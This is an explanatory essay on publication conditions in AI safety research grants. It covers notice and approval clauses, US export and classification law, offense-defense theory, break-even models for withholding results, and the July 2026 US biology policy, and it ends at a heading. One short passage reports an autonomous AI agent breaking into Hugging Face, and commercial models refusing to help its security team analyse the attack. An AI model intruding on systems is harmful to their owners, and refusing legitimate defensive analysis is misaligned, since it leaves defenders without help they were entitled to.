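# Publication review and restricted release as conditions of AI research grants

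## What publication conditions on research grants are

A publication condition is a term of a research grant or contract that limits when, how or to whom researchers may release their results. Companies write such terms to protect patents and trade secrets, and governments have written them to keep militarily useful findings from rival states. Funders of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research may have another motive, because a finding that makes an AI system safer often makes it more capable too. A funder may therefore also be funding more powerful systems, and may want a say in who learns the method and when. The case for restricting publication depends on whether it delays the spread of AI capabilities more than it delays safety research.

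### One grant, from manuscript to release

A charitable foundation might give a US university laboratory $500,000 to study why AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, drift from their instructions. That is an ordinary sum for the field. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

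In the fourteenth month, the group finds a training method that halves the drift, which is what the foundation paid for. The retrained agents can also finish jobs twice as long as before, a capability AI companies want to sell.

The grant agreement requires the lead researcher to send the foundation any manuscript, code or trained model from the project thirty days before release. A programme officer reads the manuscript and asks an outside expert for a confidential opinion. On day twenty, the officer asks the researchers to publish the measurements of drift now but hold back the training code for six months, sharing it in the meantime with four named safety groups. If the agreement contains a notice clause, the researchers can decline and post everything on day thirty-one, but if it contains an approval clause, they can't release anything until the foundation consents.

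The list of things that trigger review matters as much as that sentence. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) criticized US biology policy for concentrating on formal publication, when scientists share results through seminars, blogs and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) long before a journal prints them. A clause that covered only journal submissions would miss most of the ways AI researchers release their work. Even a broad clause is hard to apply when a doctoral student explains the method at a job interview.

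### From notice to classification

Notice and approval clauses determine who makes the final decision about publication. Under either kind of clause, a reviewer can ask for delay, redaction or release only to approved readers, and one agreement may combine these. Classification requires government authority.

| Condition | Who decides | What triggers review | How long it may take | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
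| Notice | The researchers, after hearing the funder | A planned release | A fixed window, thirty days in the imagined grant | Unnecessary, since the funder cannot forbid release |
| Approval | The funder | A planned release | No limit unless the agreement sets one | Only if the agreement provides one |
| Delay | The funder, within agreed limits | A patent filing, or a security flaw awaiting repair | Until a set date or event | Rarely worth the time if the delay is short |
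| Redaction | The funder, usually after talks with the researchers | A detail that a malicious reader would need | Often indefinite | Only if the agreement provides one |
| Approved readers | Whoever keeps the list of readers | A result too useful to bury and too risky to post | Until the keeper opens the list | Excluded readers have none unless the keeper offers one |
| Classification | An authorised government official | Agency review before the award and periodically afterwards | Ten years by default, up to twenty-five for sensitive material | Authorised holders of the information may challenge the decision, ultimately before an interagency panel |

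Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the time limits on classification and the right to challenge it. The duty to review research awards comes from a 1985 White House directive, described below. For the other conditions, the two sides set any deadlines and appeals in their written agreement. A researcher who signs an approval clause with no deadline has in effect accepted a possible permanent ban on publication, and returning the unspent money would not necessarily lift the restriction on results the grant had already paid for.

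Redacting papers and restricting them to approved readers are both hard to do in practice. Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that his journal had decided in 2012 against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected recipients. He argued that removing key data or methods stops other scientists from checking the work or building on it, and that nobody had settled who would hold the restricted data, who would pick the readers, or how a university would keep the material confidential. The US policies of 2012 and 2014 on dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science work that someone could directly misapply to cause great harm, still allowed all these measures. An agency that found a risk had to agree on a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution, and the plan could set the content, timing and possibly the audience of a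 publication.

### When one result serves both purposes

A dual-use result is a finding that can be used for both benefit and serious harm. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gives a standard example in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026): the skills a model uses to find and patch security holes also help an attacker exploit them. The company suspects that some skills do not help defenders and attackers equally, and it invited researchers to test whether training can improve defensive skills while barely improving offensive ones.

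An entangled result is an AI finding that advances both safety and capabilities. This creates a problem even if nobody misuses the finding. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it numerical rewards, and before 2017 researchers usually had to write the rule for those rewards by hand. That is easy for a game score and very hard for an aim like "be helpful". Christiano, Leike and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, offered another route in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict the person's choices:

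$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here $R(A)$ is the total score that the reward model gives to clip A. The system then trains to raise its score, and the person compares more clips. The researchers taught the system to play Atari games and move simulated robots using human judgements on less than one per cent of its interactions.

The formula is the same whatever the person is judging, so raters can push the system towards honesty by rewarding honest answers, or towards better code by rewarding code that works. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models and found that its raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, that November.

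On one reading, a safety project supplied the step that turned an erratic text predictor into a mass-market product, and the money and competition that followed sped up the whole field. On the other, the method gave developers a practical way to make models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and gave safety researchers a base for work on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Christiano defended the second view in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that simpler techniques, such as training on examples of good answers, would have delivered much of the commercial benefit anyway, and that holding the method back would have hidden what models could already do, making later progress more abrupt.

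The capability gain is easier to document, because raters' preferences and product launches are recorded. How much of it the 2017 paper caused is harder to establish, because that depends on how soon another group would have found the method or a substitute. A foundation reviewing the manuscript in 2017 would have read about Atari games and simulated robots, five years before the product that made the question urgent. With an approval clause, the foundation could have stopped the paper, but it would have had very little basis for deciding whether to do so.

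### The US default: classified or unrestricted

During the Cold War, the US government adopted a default for the research it funds that leaves little room for such clauses. The Reagan White House set it out in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually cited as National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, though a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson had found that open university science was a minor source.

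The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers normally publish and share freely with other scientists. This excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Before making an award, an agency must decide whether the work needs classification. If it does, the agency controls the results through standard classification procedures. Otherwise, the agency may not restrict how the research is conducted or reported, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The agency must also review its awards periodically, so it can reconsider classification after work has begun.

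An agency that follows the directive therefore cannot ask for a six-month delay on an unclassified AI paper that it finds somewhat worrying, unless Congress has passed a law that allows it. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan and David Relman of Stanford objected to this lack of a middle option in a paper for the National Academies, arguing that much research falls between work that scientists should share openly and work that warrants classification. Imperiale suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information instead of releasing it immediately. Others at the same meetings replied that foreign governments now fund and publish similar work, and that officials would do better to identify dangers and counter them than to keep information secret.

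The policy has lasted. In 2010 Under Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter again told the military departments not to restrict fundamental research results unless they were classified, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm's briefing from March, treats NSDD-189 as current but warns that concern about China is narrowing the conditions under which the US government accepts open research. So far, much of the pressure concerns who takes part in research. The research-security measures in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), issued in August, include a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities and closer vetting of proposals, but not prepublication review.

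### How accepting a restriction can forfeit the export exclusion

NSDD-189 does not bind the imagined foundation, which spends private money, but the university that takes the grant is still subject to export law. The Export Administration Regulations restrict transfers of certain technology and software with both civil and military uses. Even showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" and require a licence.

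Universities mostly avoid this through the fundamental research exclusion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the exclusion as section 734.8 of the regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. An approval clause in the imagined grant would undo the exclusion.

1. Without the clause, the group's training method arises from fundamental research and the group intends to publish it. The regulations do not apply to it, and a doctoral student from China can work on it like anyone else in the laboratory.
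2. The university signs the approval clause. Under section 734.8, researchers "intend" to publish a result only to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction, and now they are not.
3. The university's lawyers look for an exception. A sponsor's review does no damage if its sole purpose is to protect patent rights and it causes only a temporary delay, or if its sole purpose is to catch proprietary information that the sponsor itself supplied. A review for AI hazards fits neither description.
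4. The unpublished method may now fall under the regulations. The student does not automatically need a licence: that depends, as Mayer Brown explain, on the nature of the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. But somebody has to work out the answer before the student sees the code.
5. The foundation consents to publication, or the restriction expires. The results then qualify as fundamental research again.

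COGR and AAU, two associations that represent US research universities, described the loss more starkly in *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), warning that any agreement to restrict publication "destroys" the exclusion. Under the present text, the loss lasts only as long as the restriction, though that may be most of a doctoral student's degree.

A notice clause is much safer, because the researchers keep the final decision. It still carries some risk, because the regulations' list of permitted delays does not include a thirty-day hold for a hazard review. The definition of fundamental research excludes work whose researchers accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons", and a foundation worried about runaway AI might claim to have neither reason. A university would be unwise to rely on that argument, because the separate requirement of freedom to publish applies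 whatever the reason for the restriction. Research that goes through voluntary review by the US government still counts as intended for publication once the researchers release it in line with the review, but the regulations contain no equivalent for review by a private foundation.

The restriction can also come indirectly. A company with a defence contract may hire a university for part of the work and pass down a term requiring official approval of any release. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, guidance from a partnership of universities and companies, lists such inherited terms among the ways to lose the exclusion. It also notes that the exclusion protects only results. If a company shares export-controlled technical information with the laboratory, that information stays controlled even if the group can publish its own findings freely.

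Universities hold few export licences and keep their buildings open to students of every nationality, so many would rather refuse a clause requiring approval to publish than restrict who can enter a laboratory. A foundation that wants a hazard review therefore has a practical reason to ask for notice before publication instead of requiring approval, whatever its view of openness.

### Why use a grant term, and whom it binds

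A private foundation's leverage over publication comes before it awards a grant, when the researchers want its money and there are no results yet to dispute. It cannot classify a paper or pass a law. Imperiale made a related argument about public funders to the National Academies. He thought journal editors and reviewers were poorly trained to spot dangerous research, and he wanted funding agencies to identify risky projects at the start and plan for them. A grant term also lets a funder treat projects differently, whereas a general law would have to describe the danger in advance for everyone.

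The alternatives also have problems. Export controls do not cover conversations among US citizens inside the United States. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers at Covington & Burling, told the same inquiry that extending those controls to privately generated research could provoke free speech challenges under the First Amendment. They added that stricter rules might lead researchers to skip security review and rely instead on the exceptions for public material.

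A grant term binds only those who take the money. The DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 likewise did not apply to institutions without US government funding, and the clearest penalty for breaking them was the loss of that funding. This leaves a wide gap in AI, because the companies with the largest computers and most advanced models pay for their own research. If one of them discovers the imagined group's training method during the six-month delay, it can publish the method, sell it or keep it secret, because it has no contract with the foundation.

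## Theory: when withholding a result slows capabilities more than safety

A publication condition delays only people who would not otherwise learn the result. If AI companies work out a withheld training method within weeks while university safety groups wait a year for it, the condition slows safety research more than capabilities research.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research that people could misuse leads, on balance, to more misuse or less. They left out structural effects, such as military instability, and the ordinary benefits of open science, which they thought might outweigh the harm to security. For an entangled result, the nearest equivalents to their attackers and defenders are developers who would use it to build more powerful systems and researchers who would use it to make systems safer. The fit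 is imperfect because a developer need not intend any harm. But most of their factors still apply, and they suggested in an appendix that their reasoning also covers people who use a technology carelessly.

### What each side gains from publication

Publication gives little help to attackers who would have gained the knowledge anyway. They might discover it independently or get it from other attackers who have. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude that argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A foundation can't fully follow this advice, because a rival group it doesn't fund could publish the result next month, whether or not that group should.

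Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything they need, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of practice. Defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since a detector's design may show how to evade it.

The people who gain most are therefore in the middle, skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and where it lies depends on what the researchers release. A deep insight helps even very capable groups that had not quite reached it. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights matter most to those who can't afford the computing needed for training. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, listed eight grades of availability, from a bare idea to a finished product, and warned that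 the idea alone may prompt someone to build it. In the imagined grant, holding back the training code for six months would hamper a small company more than a large one, whose engineers might reconstruct the method from a hint that it exists.

The same two considerations apply to defenders: whether they would have known anyway, and whether they can use the knowledge. Three more considerations determine whether that knowledge leads to protection.

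- **Effort.** Publication may draw more people into looking for a solution, or it may tell them about a danger they already knew.
- **A workable defence.** Sometimes a small change removes the weakness. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, by contrast, helps a country build a bomb and does nothing for anyone designing a bunker.
- **Adoption.** A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building.

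Companies may adopt an entangled result quickly, however, because they have a commercial reason to use a safety method that also improves their products. They did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The capability gain then spreads as fast as the safety method.

### Why software flaws are a doubtful guide

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. OpenAI and its critics both borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before the public.

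Disclosure suits software flaws because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change than software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection software may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and screening every call would require surveillance and produce false alarms. The defenders are sometimes large technology companies whose many AI researchers could have reached a published insight unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication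 does less for security in AI than in computer security, and that it does net harm in a significant fraction of cases.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws a more favourable lesson from the same field. Security researchers have overwhelmingly supported work on tools that criminals could misuse, because the same tools protect dissidents and journalists and because reducing a harm requires studying it. The paper accepts that this judgement depends on context.

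Shevlane and Dafoe's objection is stronger against publishing a voice cloner than against publishing a safety method, such as one for reducing an agent's drift. One company can apply the safety method to a model that millions of people use, so it resembles a software patch more than a defence against faked voices does. But the method can also be used to build more capable agents, and no patch can prevent that use.

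### Prudence and openness, with the replies

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says that AI research should stay open to all, but that restricting dissemination is prudent when misuse is likely to endanger the public. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, argued that people who weigh these principles differently often disagree about the risks on each side, whether restriction works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. They also noted that AI researchers seldom release everything needed to run or replicate their work, so the alternative to restriction is usually partial openness.

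The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that safety researchers would probably share their work in any case, so a general increase in openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research, leaving less time to prepare. He also thought it plausible that a philanthropic funder would speed progress more by supporting open science, at least in theoretical work and process improvements. A foundation that wants to slow capabilities might take that as a reason for secrecy.

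Bostrom thought the effect on speed would be modest. A larger problem for the foundation is that his argument assumes safety work is already open, while a clause in a safety grant restricts that work. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else, but publishing entangled results does reveal too much.

Bostrom gave more weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they reach the final stages of development close together. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. With a rival just behind, it can't pause without giving up the lead, and it can't accept a safety measure that makes the system much slower. Secrecy preserves some of that lead. Bostrom replied to his own argument that if the dangerous stage is far off, anything published today would have spread by then anyway,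 so early openness does little harm, but this reply weakens as that stage approaches.

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, added that a published result can't be taken back, whereas a withheld one can be released later. It also invoked the "unilateralist's curse": even if 90 per cent of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the remaining 10 per cent may be the most likely to press ahead, so indiscriminate sharing favours them. Withholding is only partly reversible, though, because even if a foundation releases a paper a year later, safety researchers will have worked for that year without it.

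Bostrom suggested that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because abilities give clearer feedback. Outside researchers might correct this bias, and they may care more about safety than a company does because safety benefits everyone. But secrecy also stops outsiders from making systems more capable, so openness favors safety only if safety gains more from outside help than capabilities do. Bostrom thought this plausible, except when the original group is unusually conscientious, because less careful newcomers might dilute its focus on safety.

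Whittlestone and Ovadya also worried that restricting research could leave control of AI to a few wealthy organisations and countries. They answered that legitimate, well-established institutions could make the publication decisions, so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. A programme officer reading manuscripts alone would not meet that standard. A common objection to withholding a result is that somebody else will release it anyway. They replied that even a short delay may leave time to build defences. Whether it does depends on how long the delay lasts for each group.

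### A break-even calculation

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A foundation restricts an entangled result for 12 months. Capability developers rediscover it privately after 4 months, so the restriction delays them by 4. A share $a$ of safety researchers has access from the start, and the rest wait the full 12. The average delay to safety research is $12(1-a)$ months. If a month of delay matters equally on both sides, the restriction helps only when

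$$4 > 12(1-a), \quad \text{or} \quad a > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The foundation must therefore give immediate access to more than two thirds of the safety researchers who could use the result, weighted by how much useful work each would do with it. Ten strong groups might account for most of that work, but the total also includes the work of a student whom nobody thought to put on the access list.

More generally, let the restriction last $T$ months and private rediscovery take $r$ months, with $r$ no longer than $T$. Let $w$ be the cost of a month's delay to safety divided by the benefit of a month's delay to capabilities. The restriction helps when

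$$a > 1 - \frac{r}{wT}.$$

| Change to the example | Delay to developers | Average delay to safety researchers | Access share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | $12(1-a)$ | More than 2/3 |
| Private rediscovery after 1 month | 1 month | $12(1-a)$ | More than 11/12 |
| Private rediscovery after 8 months | 8 months | $12(1-a)$ | More than 1/3 |
| Half the developers rediscover it after 4 months, half wait 12 | 8 months on average | $12(1-a)$ | More than 1/3 |
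| Public rediscovery after 4 months | 4 months | $4(1-a)$ | Any above zero |
| A month of safety delay counts double | 4 months | $12(1-a)$ | More than 5/6 |
| A month of capability delay counts double | 4 months | $12(1-a)$ | More than 1/3 |

Public rediscovery makes the restriction easier to justify, because when another group publishes the method in month 4, the excluded safety researchers get it as well as developers. Private rediscovery is worse, since a company has the method while the excluded researchers wait eight more months for it.

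Once the developers have privately rediscovered the method, those extra months no longer delay them, so in this model the best restriction ends on the day they find it. A four-month restriction would help at any access share above zero, with a gain of $4a$ months. The foundation doesn't know the rediscovery date in advance and won't learn of a private rediscovery when it happens. An approval clause with no deadline is therefore a poor choice even for a funder convinced that some delay is worthwhile. Measured rediscovery times in AI, discussed later, matter for the same reason.

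People are likely to disagree most about the weight $w$. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two years may value each month of capability delay very highly. If Christiano is right that secrecy makes later progress more abrupt, a month of delay may be worth nothing or do harm. No level of access for safety researchers would then justify the restriction on these grounds.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses probabilities instead of fixed dates. The paper is about releasing trained models, but its reasoning also applies to methods. In the model, adversaries and defenders without access look for a substitute, and each has a constant chance per unit of time of finding one. Restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. That alone does not justify release, because releasing a model also equips casual wrongdoers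 who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the copies.

Commey also calculated the chance that a head start for selected defenders achieves anything. If they put protection in place at rate $\mu$ per year, adversaries find a substitute at rate $\lambda$, and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the chance that protection comes first is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right).$$

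If rediscovery takes four months on average ($\lambda = 3$) and approved safety groups need six months on average to turn the result into working protection ($\mu = 2$), a one-year head start succeeds about 40 per cent of the time. Extending the head start to two years adds less than half a percentage point, whereas halving the time the safety groups need raises the chance to 57 per cent. On these numbers, the foundation would gain more by paying for engineers than by extending the secrecy.

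Commey's parameters are illustrative too, and the best policy changes with them. Of the 2,048 combinations he tested, openly released weights with built-in safeguards were best in 44 per cent, a head start followed by release in 31 per cent, and permanently controlled access in 18 per cent. The share for controlled access varied from 8 to 32 per cent when he narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. Settling the question with this model would require measurements of how quickly each group finds substitutes, which Commey lists among the quantities nobody has measured.

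Commey does describe one case in which restriction hindered defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team finished the work with an openly available model on its own machines. The case concerns access to models rather than papers, and Commey notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison.

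### How AI research agents change the balance

Research agents are AI systems that propose and run experiments with little supervision. The Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argued that they make the dual-use problem "fundamentally asymmetric". If a technology lets people cause a catastrophe with widely available materials, one disclosure may be enough to lead to one, and agents that produce new knowledge quickly could spread such knowledge irreversibly. The researchers acknowledged the opposing view that restriction concentrates power and that wide access may speed up countermeasures, but they doubted that this holds for biological risks. They suggested giving approved researchers access to sensitive systems through monitored online services that check identities and record use.

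The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) is more cautious. It calls the balance between offence and defence unsettled because the same agent can speed up both, and notes that no public benchmark yet measures which gains more.

Shevlane and Dafoe's middle zone shows why it is hard to predict whether AI agents strengthen or weaken the case for withholding a result. An agent that turns a paper into working code lets less skilled groups use what they read, so publication spreads a capability further. An agent that invents and tests training methods speeds up independent rediscovery, so withholding a result delays others less.

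The second effect may be especially large in AI. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to speed up research more in fields where computers can check the results than in fields that need laboratories or clinical trials. Testing a new training method takes computing time, but no animals or patients. Delays that worked in biology may therefore be a poor guide for a funder estimating how long an AI method would stay secret.

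Agents could also help the excluded safety researchers rediscover the method. If these researchers take $s$ months and developers take $r$, both within the period of restriction, the break-even share is $1 - r/s$. Suppose agents cut the developers' time from four months to one, and the safety researchers' time from twelve to three. The foundation still needs to give two thirds of safety researchers access to break even, but at any share above that, the restriction gains only a quarter as much. If companies run far more agents than universities do, developers speed up more and the required share rises. Tomašev and colleagues expect unequal access to computing to widen existing disparities in research, so this is a serious possibility.

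### Leaks

The simple calculation assumes that approved readers keep the result secret. Commey counts leaks among the ways adversaries acquire a capability, but his model of the head start omits leaks from the selected defenders. Such leaks matter to a foundation because it can reach a high access share only by admitting many people.

Suppose the foundation approves 100 readers, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing the method to a developer after one month. The chance of at least one leak is then 63 per cent. The developers' expected delay falls from 4 months to about 2.1, and the access share needed rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Reaching that share means approving more readers, which further raises the chance of a leak. A public leak at least gives the excluded safety researchers the method too, but if it leaks privately to one company, they still have to wait.

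### The loss of outside error-checking

A withheld result may also be wrong. Other researchers find mistakes by rerunning the code or trying the method on new systems and failing to reproduce the claimed gain. *Autonomous Research Agents* compares withholding a codebase, which prevents others from reproducing a scientific claim, to giving only brief and limited access to a model, which prevents them from substantiating a claim that it is safe. In the imagined grant, the method might appear to halve an agent's drift only on the laboratory's own tests. Approved groups might then build on it for a year without noticing a problem that outside researchers would have caught.

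Measuring the delay in months misses this harm, because early access to a false result can be worse than no access. The harm is also greater for safety research if Bostrom is right that developers fool themselves more easily about safety than about capabilities. Users will notice fairly soon if a system lacks a claimed capability, but a failed safety method may go unnoticed until the system meets an unusual situation.

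A funder can replace some of the outside checking that is lost when a result is withheld. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes standards for scoring safety research, accepts withholding if the researchers list what they have held back, justify it, explain the mitigations and how others can get access, and set a condition for reconsidering the decision. It separately asks for independent verification of the central claim, for instance by a team that repeats the work. A funder could pay for that replication while the result is restricted. One hired team is still a weak substitute for scrutiny by a whole field, particularly if the funder picks people who share the original group's assumptions.

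### Reviewers who cannot foresee the use

All these calculations also assume that someone has correctly identified which results to restrict. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that reviewers could do this by studying one paper at a time, and recommended judging the family of methods a paper is likely to lead to. Some critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 said that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but later research soon began to remove that limitation. Research on generating images also became useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos.

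Whittlestone and Ovadya preferred to assess risks before research begins, as ethics boards do for studies on human subjects, but conceded that this is difficult because so much AI research aims at general abilities. If a foundation can't tell fourteen months into a grant what a method will do, it probably couldn't tell when it made the award.

Even a fairly good reviewer can do more harm than good if few papers deserve restriction. Suppose that 5 of 100 safety manuscripts contain something developers would want, and the other 95 help only safety. The reviewer catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 19 of the 95. The foundation restricts all 23 for a year but gives three quarters of safety researchers immediate access, which is above the two thirds required by the earlier calculation. Developers lose 4 months on each of 4 results, or 16 months in total. Safety research loses an average of 3 months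 on each of 23 results, or 69 months in total. The policy is justified only if a month of capability delay is worth more than four months of safety delay.

A reviewer who wrongly flags only one harmless paper in twenty would narrow the gap, but safety would still lose about 26 months, compared with the same 16 months for capabilities. Judging whole families of methods, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise, would catch more of the dangerous papers but would probably flag more harmless ones too, since almost any advance in training could eventually contribute to a stronger system.

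Faster research makes careful review harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that institutions will need more human experts as AI agents produce more results, and that those experts may defer too readily to automated advice. A foundation with one programme officer and a growing number of manuscripts could approve nearly all of them unread or let them wait. If the approval clause sets no deadline, each week of waiting further delays safety researchers, including those the foundation would have approved to read the paper.

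## Legal texts: what grant terms require and what a court has struck down

A US university that takes federal money for risky biology must now accept terms that can govern how its researchers communicate their results. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) sets these terms and replaces the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 and the rules that followed them. The policy resembles the hazard review that the imagined AI foundation wants, but most of the review happens before the award, when there are no results to withhold.

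### The July 2026 biology policy as a funding condition

A federal policy bars agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It defines this as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the recreation of an extinct agent. If a project only has the potential to lead to one of them, an agency may still fund it after a new government-wide body reviews it, and publication terms can be added at that stage.

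Suppose a microbiologist plans an experiment that might make a bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. Before she applies, she must decide whether the work meets either definition and attest to her decision in writing. A committee at her university, with at least five expert members, helps her weigh the risks against the benefits, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. If an agency then considers funding the project, she and the committee write a fuller assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The government-wide body reads these and sends the agency its recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. In a declared emergency, or when the work is critical to national security, an agency can request a review of no more than 30 days.

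The policy calls this body an independent third party, though the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' attestations that their work fell outside the definitions.

A risk mitigation plan mainly lists changes to the experiments that will keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. Its safeguards can also include "disclosure to journal publishers ahead of manuscript submission and other information sharing management". Once the agency makes the grant, the plan is a term of the award. The university's committee checks compliance at least once a year, and the agency must approve any change to the plan.

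Warning a journal is a fairly light duty, because it gives the funder no power to stop the paper. "Other information sharing management" could cover much more. A plan might require the microbiologist to leave out a protocol, delay a preprint or share data only with approved laboratories, and the agency could make any of these a condition of the award. Yet the policy contains no procedure for reviewing a finished manuscript, no deadline for reading one and no route of appeal. The plan a grantee negotiates and the guidance from its agency will determine whether it ends up with something like a notice clause or an approval clause.

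Journals remain free to decide what to do with a warning. The policy suggests that editors consider stricter review for manuscripts on potential gain-of-function work, but researchers have to describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal advises authors to identify such details. Unless the plan covers informal releases such as blog posts, which have no cover letter, the policy has the same weakness that the National Academies criticized in its predecessors.

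Communication also affects which projects need review. Under the policy, the consequences that can make research dangerous include information hazards, meaning harm caused by the spread of knowledge. Lead researchers must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks alongside biological ones. Separately, institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety and security of life-science research. The policy doesn't tie that duty to any particular project or plan.

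#### Penalties and reach

A researcher or institution that breaks these terms may lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count as a violation by the whole university. Every award must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording matters under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who obtain its money through false statements. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal briefing, lists this liability among the main enforcement risks.

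The penalties can apply to honest mistakes. If a project unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours, and failure to recognise the change can carry the same penalties as failure to report it. An AI funder that copied this term would punish researchers for missing a capability gain that its own reviewers might not have foreseen, and a sensible laboratory would respond by reporting nearly everything.

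Federal money also brings obligations for research it does not fund. A university with any federal life-science funding must evaluate all its life-science projects, and each year it must report to its main federal funder any potential or actual gain-of-function work that other sponsors pay for. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, but not doing so may count against them if they apply for funding later. This gives a funder some influence beyond its own grants, but only over institutions that want its money. That usually includes university biology departments, but large AI companies have much less need of federal funding.

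It is unclear how the new policy fits with NSDD-189, which lets agencies restrict unclassified fundamental research only where a statute allows it. The policy cites a section of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 as part of its authority, but it never mentions the directive or identifies a statute that would let an agency hold back an unclassified paper. A university would therefore have grounds to object to a publication delay in its plan, but it might lose the award by objecting. The policy also leaves export controls in force, so a project could lose its fundamental research exclusion if its plan removed the freedom to publish.

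#### What agencies have issued

The policy sets several deadlines for putting these terms into effect.

| Days after issue | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the government-wide review body |
| 120 | 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials publish a list of foreign entities of concern |
| 180 | 16 January 2027 | Universities have their committees and designated officials in place, and agencies write the terms into every life-science award |

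By early October 2026 no agency appeared to have issued its guidance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, announced the policy on 28 July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), but promised only that guidance would follow within 120 days. Projects that NIH had already paused as potential gain-of-function research will stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* put implementation in mid-November.

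NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August and open for comment until 19 October, proposes new laboratory biosafety rules to replace the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA. It does not implement the July policy, although it is easy to confuse with the missing guidance.

### The exemption for computational work

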